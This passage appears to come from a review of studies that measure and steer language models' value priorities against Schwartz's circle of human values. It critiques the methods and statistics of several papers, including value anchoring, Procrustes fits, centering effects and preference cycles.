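A map of the values can show which ones are out of place, which a single correlation can't. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to six language models, 300 times for each kind of prompt. For each model and prompt, they correlated the nineteen values across the runs and used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a flat map.

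Such a map has no natural orientation, because turning or flipping it leaves all the distances unchanged. Procrustes analysis solves this by shifting, turning, flipping and often resizing one map until its points are as close as possible to the matching points on another. Rozen and colleagues fitted each model's map to the map of the 49 human groups, then added up the squared distances remaining between matching points. If both maps start at a standard size, this sum runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the sum was 0.11 with one kind of prompt and 0.71 with another.

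Pellert and colleagues fitted their map of embeddings to the same human map and measured the match with Tucker's phi. They got 0.88 on one dimension and 0.82 on the other, which they call fair. Both are below the 0.90 that Schwartz and Cieciuch required when they compared human groups.

Because Procrustes analysis always finds the best rotation, even a meaningless map will fit to some degree. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, measured the size of this effect. They fitted value directions from three models to Schwartz's theoretical circle, then did the same with random directions and with the real directions under shuffled value names. A score of 1 means a perfect fit.

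| Model | Points on the map | Real directions | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 higher-order groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 higher-order groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 higher-order groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

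With only four points to match, random directions already reach a fit of more than 0.5, so a fit of 0.6 or 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds. Han and colleagues conclude that the order of the ten values is closer to the theory than chance would make it. This is true if chance means shuffled names, but only the larger Qwen model fits clearly better than random directions.

A flat map can also look right when the full set of correlations doesn't fit a circle. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (2007) found this in human data, where the circle seemed valid under multidimensional scaling but failed stricter statistical tests.

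### A wave around the promoted value

Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as someone who cares about one value, a method called value anchoring. The anchored value should score highest, and the other scores should fall with distance, reach their lowest point on the far side of the circle, and rise again on the way back. With nineteen values, the predicted score *k* steps from the anchor is

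score = average + *A* × cos(*k* × 360°/19),

where *A* is the strength of the effect. The theory doesn't predict *A*, so researchers have to estimate it from the data.

Rozen and colleagues anchored each of the nineteen values in turn. They lined up the nineteen profiles so that the anchored value was always at position zero, then averaged them. Averaging removes the effect of each value's general popularity. For example, models tend to rate caring highly whatever the anchor, but caring appears once at every position, so it raises the whole curve equally. The averaged curve formed a wave for five of the six models.

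The wave explains why the other two tests can succeed. If every value is the anchor equally often and always produces a perfect wave, the correlation between two values across the runs is exactly the cosine of the angle between them. The formula √(2(1 − *r*)) converts those correlations to the straight-line distances between points on a circle, so the map is a perfect circle. A circular map made from anchored runs is therefore largely the same finding as the wave, and the two should not count as separate evidence.

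*Steering Geometry* uses a similar test for steering vectors. It steers toward each value and records how much more or less often the model picks the answers that express each of the other nineteen. It then groups the 380 results by distance around the circle and checks whether the average effect falls as the distance grows from one step to ten. The test doesn't account for the size of the effects, so a method with tiny side effects in the right order scores as well as a method with large side effects in the same order.

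### The spacing and the order are choices

Because the theory specifies only the order of the values, the cosine prediction can be wrong even where the theory is right. The angle between two values also depends on how finely researchers divide the circle. For example, stimulation and achievement have only hedonism between them in both the ten-value and the twenty-value versions, so they are two steps apart in each. Two steps are 72 degrees with ten values and 36 degrees with twenty, so the predicted similarity of the same two values rises from 0.31 to 0.81.

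Spacing ten values evenly also puts tradition and conformity 36 degrees apart, although they share a wedge in Schwartz's theory. A layout that followed the theory would give them the same angle and space the nine wedges 40 degrees apart.

The order of the values is also open to question. *Steering Geometry* puts universalism next to self-direction, as Schwartz did in 1992, but the 49-group study found benevolence in that position. On a nineteen-value circle with the older order, caring is four steps from self-direction in thought, so the predicted similarity is 0.25. If benevolence borders self-direction, the distance is one or two steps and the predicted similarity is at least 0.79. A model that matched the recent human data would therefore score lower on this pair under the older order.

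### What centering does to the numbers

Raw steering vectors often have a lot in common with one another, as do raw embeddings. Pellert and colleagues found, as earlier researchers had, that embeddings of questionnaire items rarely correlate negatively, because all the items share general features of language. When they subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items, negative correlations appeared.

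Centering, which subtracts the average from each vector, can make similar vectors point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, because centering removes what the vectors share and keeps only their difference. A negative cosine after centering therefore means that two values differ relative to the whole set, but it doesn't show that the model treats them as opposites.

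Centering also fixes the average cosine. The ideal circle is already centered because its twenty evenly spaced directions cancel out, so the cosines between any one value and the other nineteen add up to −1 and average −1/19, or about −0.05. Any twenty centered vectors of equal length have the same average, even if they were unrelated before centering. As with centered survey scores, a slightly negative average is therefore not evidence for the circle.

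The same caution applies to side effects. Some steering vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to raise, so *Steering Geometry* subtracts the row and column averages from its table of effects. Suppose steering toward power raises achievement by 10 points, personal security by 6 and tolerance by 2. Subtracting the average of 6 gives +4, 0 and −4. Tolerance now appears to have fallen, although the steering raised it. Checking whether steering lowers opposing values therefore requires the original numbers.

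### Pairs that share a value

The 190 pairs come from only twenty vectors, and each vector is part of nineteen pairs, so a poor vector for humility would distort nineteen cosines. *Steering Geometry* calculates its p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship) as if the 190 pairs were independent. The p-value it reports for its best correlation, below one in ten trillion, is therefore far too small.

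A permutation test avoids this problem. The researcher keeps the model's table of similarities fixed, shuffles the twenty value names at random, and recalculates the correlation with the circle. After perhaps 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real names. Each shuffle moves all nineteen of a vector's similarities together, so the shuffled tables have the same dependence between pairs as the real one. A correlation of 0.5 would probably still be statistically significant, but 10,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value much below one in 10,000.

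Passing the test rules out a random order but doesn't establish a circle. Eleven of the 190 pairs join two parts of the same broad value, such as the two kinds of power or two of the four kinds of universalism, and the parts in each pair are at most three steps apart. Suppose a model assigned one high similarity to all eleven of these pairs and one low similarity to every other pair. Its similarities would contain no information about which broad values are neighbors or opposites, yet they would correlate with the predicted ones at about 0.34. A fairer test of the order would shuffle the broad values as blocks, keeping their parts together.

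P-values can also be too small when a test treats resamples as independent data. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) took 100 random resamples of its data, calculated the correlation between model and human answers in each, and tested whether the average of the 100 correlations differed from zero. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead would make the standard error in this test ten times smaller without adding any data. The spread of the correlations across resamples is a better measure of the uncertainty.

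### People, runs and conversations

Schwartz computed his correlations across people. A correlation across repeated runs of one model measures something else, and what it measures depends on why the runs differ.

If the prompt is always the same, the runs differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Rozen and colleagues found very little variation with a plain prompt. When they turned the randomness down to zero, one model gave identical scores for some values every time, so they could not calculate correlations. If the prompts differ, the correlations mostly show how the model responds to differences the researchers introduced. When researchers anchor every value equally often, they create an artificial population in which each value has the same number of devoted supporters, which no survey would find.

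Koo and colleagues compute correlations across conversations, while Pellert and colleagues compute them across the elements of an embedding, treating each element like one survey respondent. All of these correlations can produce a circle, but for different reasons. Only correlations from runs in which researchers changed one value and measured the others are direct evidence about the side effects of steering.

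### Circles in a shuffled order

Any circular structure might improve a system a little, even if it doesn't follow Schwartz's order. To check this, researchers can repeat an experiment with the values in random order around the circle. Yeste and Rosso (2026) did this in *Beyond Independent Labels* with a program that detects which of the nineteen values a sentence expresses. They trained it on about 45,000 sentences that people had labeled and tested it on about 14,600 others.

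The first experiment used the circle during training, penalizing the program for giving probability to values far around the circle from the correct ones. A measure of such errors fell from 0.134 to 0.131 with the values in Schwartz's order, and to 0.127 with the order shuffled. Neither change was statistically significant, and Schwartz's order had no advantage over the shuffled one.

Yeste and Rosso then left the trained program unchanged and used the circle only to choose the final set of labels. The procedure favored combinations of values within two steps of each other and penalized combinations at least eight steps apart. They measured the results with a score that is lower when the program's mistakes fit the circle better. The correct order of values reduced the score from 0.563 to 0.548, while a shuffled order reduced it only to 0.562. The difference between the two orders was significant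 in all five repetitions of the experiment.

This result is weaker than it looks because the measure is based on Schwartz's order, which gives a procedure that follows that order a built-in advantage over one that follows another. Accuracy in matching the human labels, which doesn't depend on the circle, was practically the same with both orders, and the procedure changed the labels of only about 2.5% of the test sentences. The experiment shows that the circle can make a program's output more consistent with the theory, but not that it helps the program recognize values.

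Yeste and Rosso also described the circle in a prompt to a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The cost fell from 0.576 to 0.563, but the model assigned more labels per sentence (1.50, up from 1.07) and became slightly less accurate. They did not try a prompt with a shuffled circle, so something other than the correct order may have lowered the cost.

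## Value structure in models that have not been steered

Language models learn much of the value circle from ordinary text, before anyone steers them. A circle in a steered model's answers may therefore come partly from this earlier learning, so researchers need an unsteered baseline to tell how much the steering added. They have tested what unsteered models know about the relations between values and what these models choose when values conflict.

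### What the questionnaire's wording contains

Pellert and colleagues reproduced much of the pattern in human answers (a correlation of 0.74) from embeddings of the questionnaire items' wording alone, without asking a model what it values.

The researchers also checked whether the three items for each value are consistent with one another. The usual measure of reliability averaged 0.77 for the embeddings, against 0.70 for human answers and about zero for random numbers. Reliability was highest for protection of nature (0.92), whose items share an obvious subject. It was lowest for humility (0.46), the least reliable value in the human data (0.47).

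The circle partly reflects how people use language. People who write about power also tend to write about status and success, and they often describe the pursuit of power as a threat to equality. A model trained on such text learns these associations. Han and colleagues found signs of them inside chat models, where two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among ten value directions. Language may also account for some of the circle found in people, because survey respondents may answer similarly worded items in similar ways.

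The match has some weak points. Pellert and colleagues tested five embedding models and report their main results for the one that agreed best with the human data. The questionnaire is also available online, so the models' training data may have included it, along with descriptions of the theory. The researchers doubt that this matters much because they gave the models no information about the study's aim, but a model could have learned the associations from those descriptions without that information.

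Even a perfect match between a model's embeddings and Schwartz's circle wouldn't show which value the model gives up when two conflict, because embeddings only show which values are similar in meaning. A model can correctly describe the conflict between stimulation and security and still rate both as very important. It can also favor security in one conversation and stimulation in the next.

### Writing about values and recognizing them

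*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to elaborate on each of the 57 questionnaire items five times. The study then counted value words in the answers with a dictionary that assigns 1,068 words to the ten values. The prompts didn't ask the model to adopt a value.

The answers to each item contained more words for the value it measured than for any other value, but the relations between values were less accurate. When the researchers mapped the word counts and rotated the map toward Schwartz's circle, the first dimension matched fairly well (a Tucker's phi of 0.84) and the second poorly (0.41). Prompts that used definitions or value names alone raised the second figure only to 0.43 and 0.53, respectively. Universalism was near conformity and security, and self-direction and hedonism swapped positions.

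The dictionary may explain part of this, because it counts "society" and "social" as universalism words, and texts about obeying rules or keeping a country safe often use them. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced gpt-3.5-turbo.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) reversed the task and asked models to name the value in a text. Its collection has 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. A text was included only if two language models agreed on its value, and two people then labeled each text independently. At least one person chose the models' value for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

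Twenty models then listed the three most fitting values for each text. The correct value was their first choice 68% of the time and among the three 89% of the time. For comparison, a single human label agreed with the official one 78% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, reached 86%.

The errors followed the circle to a considerable extent. To estimate the pattern expected by chance, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, which preserved its overuse of certain labels.

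| Where the wrong answer fell | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| On a neighboring value | 50.9% | 24.4% |
| On the opposite value | 6.4% | 10.8% |

Distance on the circle can't explain all the errors, though, because it is the same in both directions, and many of the errors were more common in one direction than the other. The models labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. When Chetvergov and colleagues read the texts that most often caused this error, they found that the models had typically read concern for everyone as care for particular people. The models also labeled tradition as conformity far more often than the reverse. Stimulation and hedonism were an exception, because the models often mistook each for the other.

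Confusing neighboring values can still distort a profile. Of the errors, 55.5% crossed into another higher-order group, partly because some neighbors, such as security and power, belong to different groups. Over the whole collection, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Researchers often use language models to label values in text, as Koo and colleagues did with private chats, so these errors can end up in their results. Clearer instructions might reduce the errors, since the models in this study saw only the names of the values, without definitions.

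### Choices that form cycles

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, tested models' choices directly. They had GPT-4o write 3,302 stories, each with five dilemmas of rising difficulty. In one story, someone short of money finds a wallet full of cash, then a stranger demands it, and later another person threatens violence to get it. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 chose between two actions at each step and could see their earlier choices. Three language models each assigned a Schwartz value to every action, and the study used the majority label.

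Most of the models had a steady order of preference across the five steps. Universalism came first, followed by benevolence and security, with power and hedonism last. When choosing between an action that expressed universalism and one that expressed power, the models chose universalism 93% of the time. People also rank universalism and benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

Some comparisons between particular values did not fit a stable order. Most of the models usually chose tradition over conformity, and conformity over stimulation, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. A stable order would place tradition above stimulation, so the models should have chosen tradition most of the time.

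A simple model shows how large the gap is. Suppose each value has a fixed strength *s*, and value *i* wins against value *j* with probability

*sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*).

The odds then multiply along a chain of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 chose tradition over conformity 73% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1) and conformity over stimulation 81% of the time (4.3 to 1). It should therefore choose tradition over stimulation at odds of about 11.5 to 1, or 92% of the time, but it did so 50% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for each model Wu and colleagues list.

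| Model | First value over conformity | Conformity over stimulation | First value over stimulation, predicted | First value over stimulation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tradition as the first value** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| GLM-4-Air | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
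| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| **Self-direction as the first value** | | | | |
| GLM-4-Air | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The results for self-direction form cycles in which self-direction beats conformity, conformity beats stimulation, and stimulation beats self-direction. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable principles and imitate patterns that fit the context.

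The data are too thin for such a strong conclusion. Figures as round as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20, repeated across models, suggest that some pairs of values were compared in only a handful of dilemmas. The stories also differed from pair to pair, so someone with stable priorities might choose a harmless adventure over a minor custom and still refuse a dangerous adventure that breaks the rules. A fair test would hold the stakes constant across all three comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues state that models favor conformity over tradition, at 0.81, which contradicts the first step of the tradition cycle. They didn't give the dilemmas to people, so it is unclear whether human choices would form fewer cycles.

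A value profile gives each value one level of importance, and no set of such levels can reproduce a cycle. If better data confirmed the cycles, a model's profile would describe its average behavior but predict some of its choices wrongly.

### Ranking under a quota

Another way to force trade-offs is to have every respondent rank the same statements. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Q-sort, a method from psychology. Respondents sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, so respondents could move one statement up only by moving another down. The top and bottom columns held eight statements each, and even a respondent who agreed with all 140 had to put eight in the bottom column.

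Thirty-five people from 22 countries did the task. Their sorts fell into three shared viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Twelve models then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two levels of randomness, and a program filled the columns from their rankings, producing 240 sorts.

Zheng and colleagues gave each statement coordinates based on its place in the three human viewpoints. For each model, they gave the statement a second set based on how its position varied over the ten repeated sorts. They then rotated one set of coordinates onto the other and measured the match, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score was 0.372, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Unrelated coordinates would score roughly 0.1 after such a rotation, and several models did no better. A second measure, which compared the distances between statements,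 was at most 0.176.

These low scores are hard to interpret because the human coordinates reflect differences between people's outlooks, while the model coordinates reflect random variation between runs of one model. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no coordinates. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro was almost as consistent and scored close to zero. A person who gave the same considered ranking ten times would also fail this test.

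A simpler comparison from the same study avoids the problem. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was only 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities did differ from those of the 35 people, at least on this task.

The task itself may be part of the reason. Nearly anyone would accept most of the statements, so the choice of which ones to rank lowest can be close to arbitrary. In the viewpoint called empathic protection, for example, one of the eight lowest statements is that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. When the researchers rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original one at only 0.10 with randomness set to zero, and at 0.30 with more randomness.

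The study also can't show whether models arrange all of Schwartz's values in a circle, because its 140 statements leave some of them out. Of these statements, 42 concern justice and equality, one concerns hedonism, and none concerns stimulation, humility or control of resources.

Unsteered models generally vary too little in their answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They also scored about 95,000 World Values Survey participants on the same values. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across their answers than the people of the most uniform country. Most models were also farther from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

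Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that models share a narrow set of values outside the human range. But they compare single models with whole populations. One person answering the questions many times would also vary less than a country does and could easily be far from every country's average.

The narrow range of scores matters more for testing the circle, because scores that barely vary give no usable correlations. Rozen and colleagues found this with a plain prompt. Researchers who use prompts to add variation are no longer measuring an unsteered model.

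### A value system built from models' own text

Schwartz made his list for people, and models may organize values differently. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, therefore built a list from text written by models. One language model picked out statements that express a value, and another named the values. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers measured these values in the output of 33 models, each with 21 different prompts, and treated each of the 693 combinations as a survey respondent. They found five groups of values that rose and fell together.

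Most of the five groups have a close relative on Schwartz's circle, judging by the values they contain.

| Factor | Values most typical of it | Closest part of Schwartz's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Self-transcendence |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure, and low stability | Openness to change |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Conservation |
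| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement | Self-enhancement |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | None, though it resembles the "objectivity" value that Kiesel and colleagues added |

The five factors also form their own circle. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, which lies across the circle from rule-following. This agrees with Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. It is weak evidence for a circle, though, because five points have only twelve possible circular orders and Ye and colleagues didn't predict the order.

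They compared their system with Schwartz's on several tests. One used two common indexes of fit to measure how well each system's groups explained the correlations in the data. Another used each system's scores to predict which of two models was safer.

| Test | Five factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
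| Approximation error, RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy in predicting the safer model | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

The five factors do better on the first index but worse on the second. All three descriptions fit badly by the usual standards (at least 0.90 on the first and at most 0.08 on the second). The comparison also favored the new system, because Schwartz's values were represented only by words from Ye and colleagues' list, which an embedding model had matched to them by meaning.

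The advantage in predicting safety is more useful, but the ranges overlap widely. Schwartz's four groups also did better than his ten values, even though the ten make finer distinctions, so part of the difference may come from the number of scores the predictor used. In a third test, the researchers trained models toward target values expressed in each system. The five factors did slightly better than the ten values on harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40, where higher is better) and about the same on helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13).

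The five factors don't describe unsteered models either. Rozen and colleagues had designed the 21 prompts to make models express Schwartz's values, so the groups that Ye and colleagues found may partly reflect how models respond to those prompts.

The objection is most convincing about rationality. Much of what people ask of a chatbot calls for evidence and logic, which don't fit well under any of Schwartz's nineteen values. A list of values drawn from models' own text may well describe this side of models better. But steering a model toward a person's priorities also requires scores for both the person and the model on the same values. Schwartz's questionnaires provide such scores for people in dozens of countries, and Ye and colleagues offer no comparable human data for their five factors.

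## Steering by instruction

Instructions can produce the variation between runs that unsteered models lack. The main experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier, so newer models may follow value prompts more closely. The prompts also differed a lot between studies, which makes the results harder to compare.

### What goes into a value prompt

The shortest prompts contain only the name of a value. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, for example, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) told models to answer according to the value of self-direction. The model then has to infer Schwartz's definition from the name, and some of his names have other meanings, such as universalism, which is also a religious doctrine.

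Adding a definition removes this ambiguity. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that it held a given value, such as power, and then added a definition based on Schwartz's.

A prompt can also describe a person. In value anchoring, Rozen and colleagues asked models to "answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". They took the phrases from a different values questionnaire so that the prompt would not repeat the items the model then rated. Some phrases still resemble those items. For example, the phrase for caring is about helping people who are close, and one item measuring caring is about looking after people one is close to. A high score for the anchored value is therefore unsurprising, and the scores for the other eighteen values are more informative.

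Extra description can also make steering worse. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince added three descriptive words to the name of each value, choosing most of them with a dictionary database and a measure of similarity in meaning. The words for hedonism included "moral philosophy". The words for someone who does not value universalism included "evilness", and a model playing an evil person will probably score low on benevolence regardless of how it rates universalism. For someone who does not value achievement, the words included "incapable" and "stupid", and the model then gave almost every item one of the lowest ratings.

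Small changes to the questionnaire's wording can affect a model's scores. When Hyland and colleagues replaced the gender-neutral wording with feminine pronouns, GPT-4o-mini's scores changed significantly for 8 of the 19 values. Masculine pronouns significantly changed the scores for 5. The largest change came with masculine pronouns, which lowered the score for dominance over people by nearly one standard deviation of the scores across runs.

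### Value anchoring

Rozen and colleagues compared value anchoring with four other prompts:

- **Plain:** the questionnaire's instructions and nothing else
- **Demographic:** a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- **Generated persona:** a character that the model itself had described in two or three sentences
- **Name:** a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Lopez"

The researchers ran each prompt 300 times on each of the six models, with all the questionnaire items together. Asking the items one after another gave similar results in the two Llama models. They ran everything at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely word every time, apart from small computing irregularities.

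At temperature 0, these were the distances between each model's map of the values and the map of the 49 human groups (0 is a perfect match):

| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Generated persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
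| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Two results are missing for Gemma 2 27B. With the plain prompt, it gave some values the same score every time, and with the demographic prompt its answers were unusable.

Nineteen points placed at random would be an average distance of about 0.92 from the human map, even after the best rotation and resizing, so GPT-4's plain answers match the map no better than chance. This is partly because runs with a plain prompt hardly differ at temperature 0, so the correlations mostly reflect noise. Value anchoring looks better when compared with the plain prompt, where the distance falls from 0.92 to 0.23, than when compared with the other personas.

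In that comparison, anchoring worked much better than the alternatives for Gemini and the two Llama models. With GPT-4, it only slightly outperformed personas that the model had written itself (0.23 against 0.25). At a temperature of 0.7, demographic prompts brought Gemma 2 27B slightly closer to the human map than anchors did (0.15 against 0.17).

Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored maps and the human one. This is the same result in another form, because the square of each correlation is 1 minus the distance between the two maps.

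The anchors produced these maps by raising neighboring values along with the anchored one. Gemma 2 9B was the only model whose scores did not form a smooth wave around the anchor, yet its map was among the closest to the human one. This is possible because a map can be circular without a perfect wave, as long as each anchor gives neighboring values similar scores.

The published list of anchor phrases seems to have two entries swapped. It pairs dominance over people with the phrase about money and possessions, and control of resources with the phrase about authority over others. If the experiment used the list as printed, two of the nineteen anchors were one step out of place. That would blur the wave slightly but leave the maps unchanged, because the maps don't depend on the anchors' names.

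The circle also predicts what happens when a prompt rejects a value. Hyland and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini with ten personas that each valued one of Schwartz's values, ten that each rejected one, and one neutral persona, running each persona 300 times. Every persona that valued a value scored higher on it than the neutral persona did, and every persona that rejected a value scored lower on it.

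The personas that rejected self-direction or stimulation had profiles similar to those that valued conformity, security or tradition, as the circle predicts. The prompt may explain the self-direction result, because its descriptive words included "subordinate". The stimulation result is better evidence, since two of the three words in its prompt were "trait" and "deed", which are unrelated to conformity or tradition. Hyland and colleagues report that the correlations across all the personas followed the circle, but they give no measure of fit.

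### Consistent characters

Nearly all the variation between runs comes from the anchors, so the circle in the answers describes how a model infers a person's other values after being told one of them. A novelist can give characters consistent priorities without sharing them, and likewise a model's ability to play consistent characters is not evidence that it has such priorities itself. Whether a model expresses a value the same way internally with and without an instruction is a separate question that requires examining its activations.

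The model's ability to fill in a character is still useful for steering, because a user who asks for one value gets a plausible set of related ones without listing them.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that the models have a deep, implicit understanding of how human values fit together. A simpler possible explanation is that a model fills in a persona by giving high ratings to items that resemble the anchor phrase and low ratings to those that don't, since the wording of the questionnaire items already contains much of the human pattern. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

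The prompts that don't mention values are a harder test, because the model has no value phrase to match against the items. Given only a title and surname, Gemma 2 9B came within 0.12 of the human map at a temperature of 0.7. Its value priorities varied together across names much as they do across people.

Such guesses can still be inaccurate. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o left-wing and right-wing profiles, its hedonism scores differed by 0.74 points, compared with 0.03 between left-wing and right-wing people in the European Social Survey. A model can therefore reproduce the relations between values while exaggerating the differences between groups.

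If each value is the anchor about equally often, averaging over all the anchors should roughly cancel out their effects and leave the model's own tendencies. The models' average rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with the human ranking, but some of their scores were more extreme. GPT-4 gave protection of nature an average centered score of +0.98, against −0.10 in the human data, and gave dominance over people −2.14, against −1.40. Because an anchor shifts a model from its own tendencies, the same anchor can produce different profiles in different models.

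Even this starting point depends on the prompt. GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first and caring eighteenth of nineteen values with the plain questionnaire, but caring was near the top on average with anchors.

### Steering answers to everyday questions

Answers to a questionnaire may not predict the advice a model gives, so *Value Portrait* uses more realistic material. Han and colleagues collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, an advice column and an internet forum, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people then rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. An answer counts as a measure of a value if people who care more about that value rate the answer as more similar to their own thoughts.

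This avoids relying on someone's opinion about which value a text expresses, but 46 raters is a small number. In a group that size, a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4% of the time. With 520 answers and ten values, chance alone would produce about 220 such correlations. Han and colleagues found 549, so perhaps two fifths of the links between answers and values are accidental.

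To test steering, GPT-4o was told that one of the ten values was important to it and asked to rate the answers in the same way as the human participants. The table shows how its centered scores differed from those without steering.

| Value in the prompt | Change in that value | Largest rise in another value | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.48 | Security, +0.39 | Benevolence, −0.32 |
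| Stimulation | +0.33 | Hedonism, +0.67 | Universalism, −0.82 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | Stimulation, +0.24 | Benevolence, −0.89 |
| Achievement | +0.19 | Self-direction, +0.63 | Universalism, −0.67 |
| Power | +0.55 | Achievement, +0.49 | Universalism, −1.10 |
| Security | +0.56 | Self-direction, +0.84 | Stimulation, −0.67 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | Security, +0.45 | Hedonism, −0.33 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | Conformity, +0.75 | Benevolence, −0.75 |
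| Benevolence | +0.11 | Security, +1.08 | Stimulation, −0.36 |
| Universalism | +0.66 | Security, +0.59 | Power, −0.41 |

The value named in the instruction rose every time, but it rose more than all the others in only four cases. The results for power matched the circle's predictions almost exactly. Achievement, its neighbor, rose nearly as much as power, and universalism, on the opposite side, fell twice as much as power rose.

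The other prompts follow the circle less closely, but the overall pattern holds. Values one step from the named one changed by +0.22 on average, and those two, three and four steps away changed by +0.07, −0.02 and −0.23. The average for opposites was −0.18, slightly less negative than at four steps, because prompting for either self-direction or security raised the other. Without that pair, the average would be −0.38.

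Simply giving GPT-4o a demographic profile seems to make it less benevolent and more concerned with security. Han and colleagues also tested 25 such profiles, each specifying something like an age group, a religion or a level of education. Every profile lowered benevolence, by 0.45 on average, and raised security, by 0.33 on average. This effect may explain the benevolence result, from which Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

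Measured against the average demographic profile instead of no profile, the benevolence prompt raised benevolence by about 0.56 rather than 0.11. The result is still odd because security rose more, by about 0.75, but it is no longer a near-total failure to steer. The power result holds against the same baseline, with achievement up by about 0.44 and universalism down by about 0.76. A neutral profile would have been a better baseline than no profile.

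### When related value words had less effect

An earlier experiment by Moore and colleagues suggested that models could not be steered toward Schwartz's values at all. They mainly studied whether models answer controversial questions consistently, and found that large models mostly do. For the steering experiment, they gave models single items from the 21-item questionnaire, to be answered "like me" or "not like me". They added one value word to the prompt at a time and ranked twelve such words by their influence on the answer.

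If steering worked, the word that matched the item should have had the most influence. For example, "self-direction" should affect an item about creativity more than "universalism" does. Instead, unrelated words often had more influence than the matching one, and no model did much better than chance.

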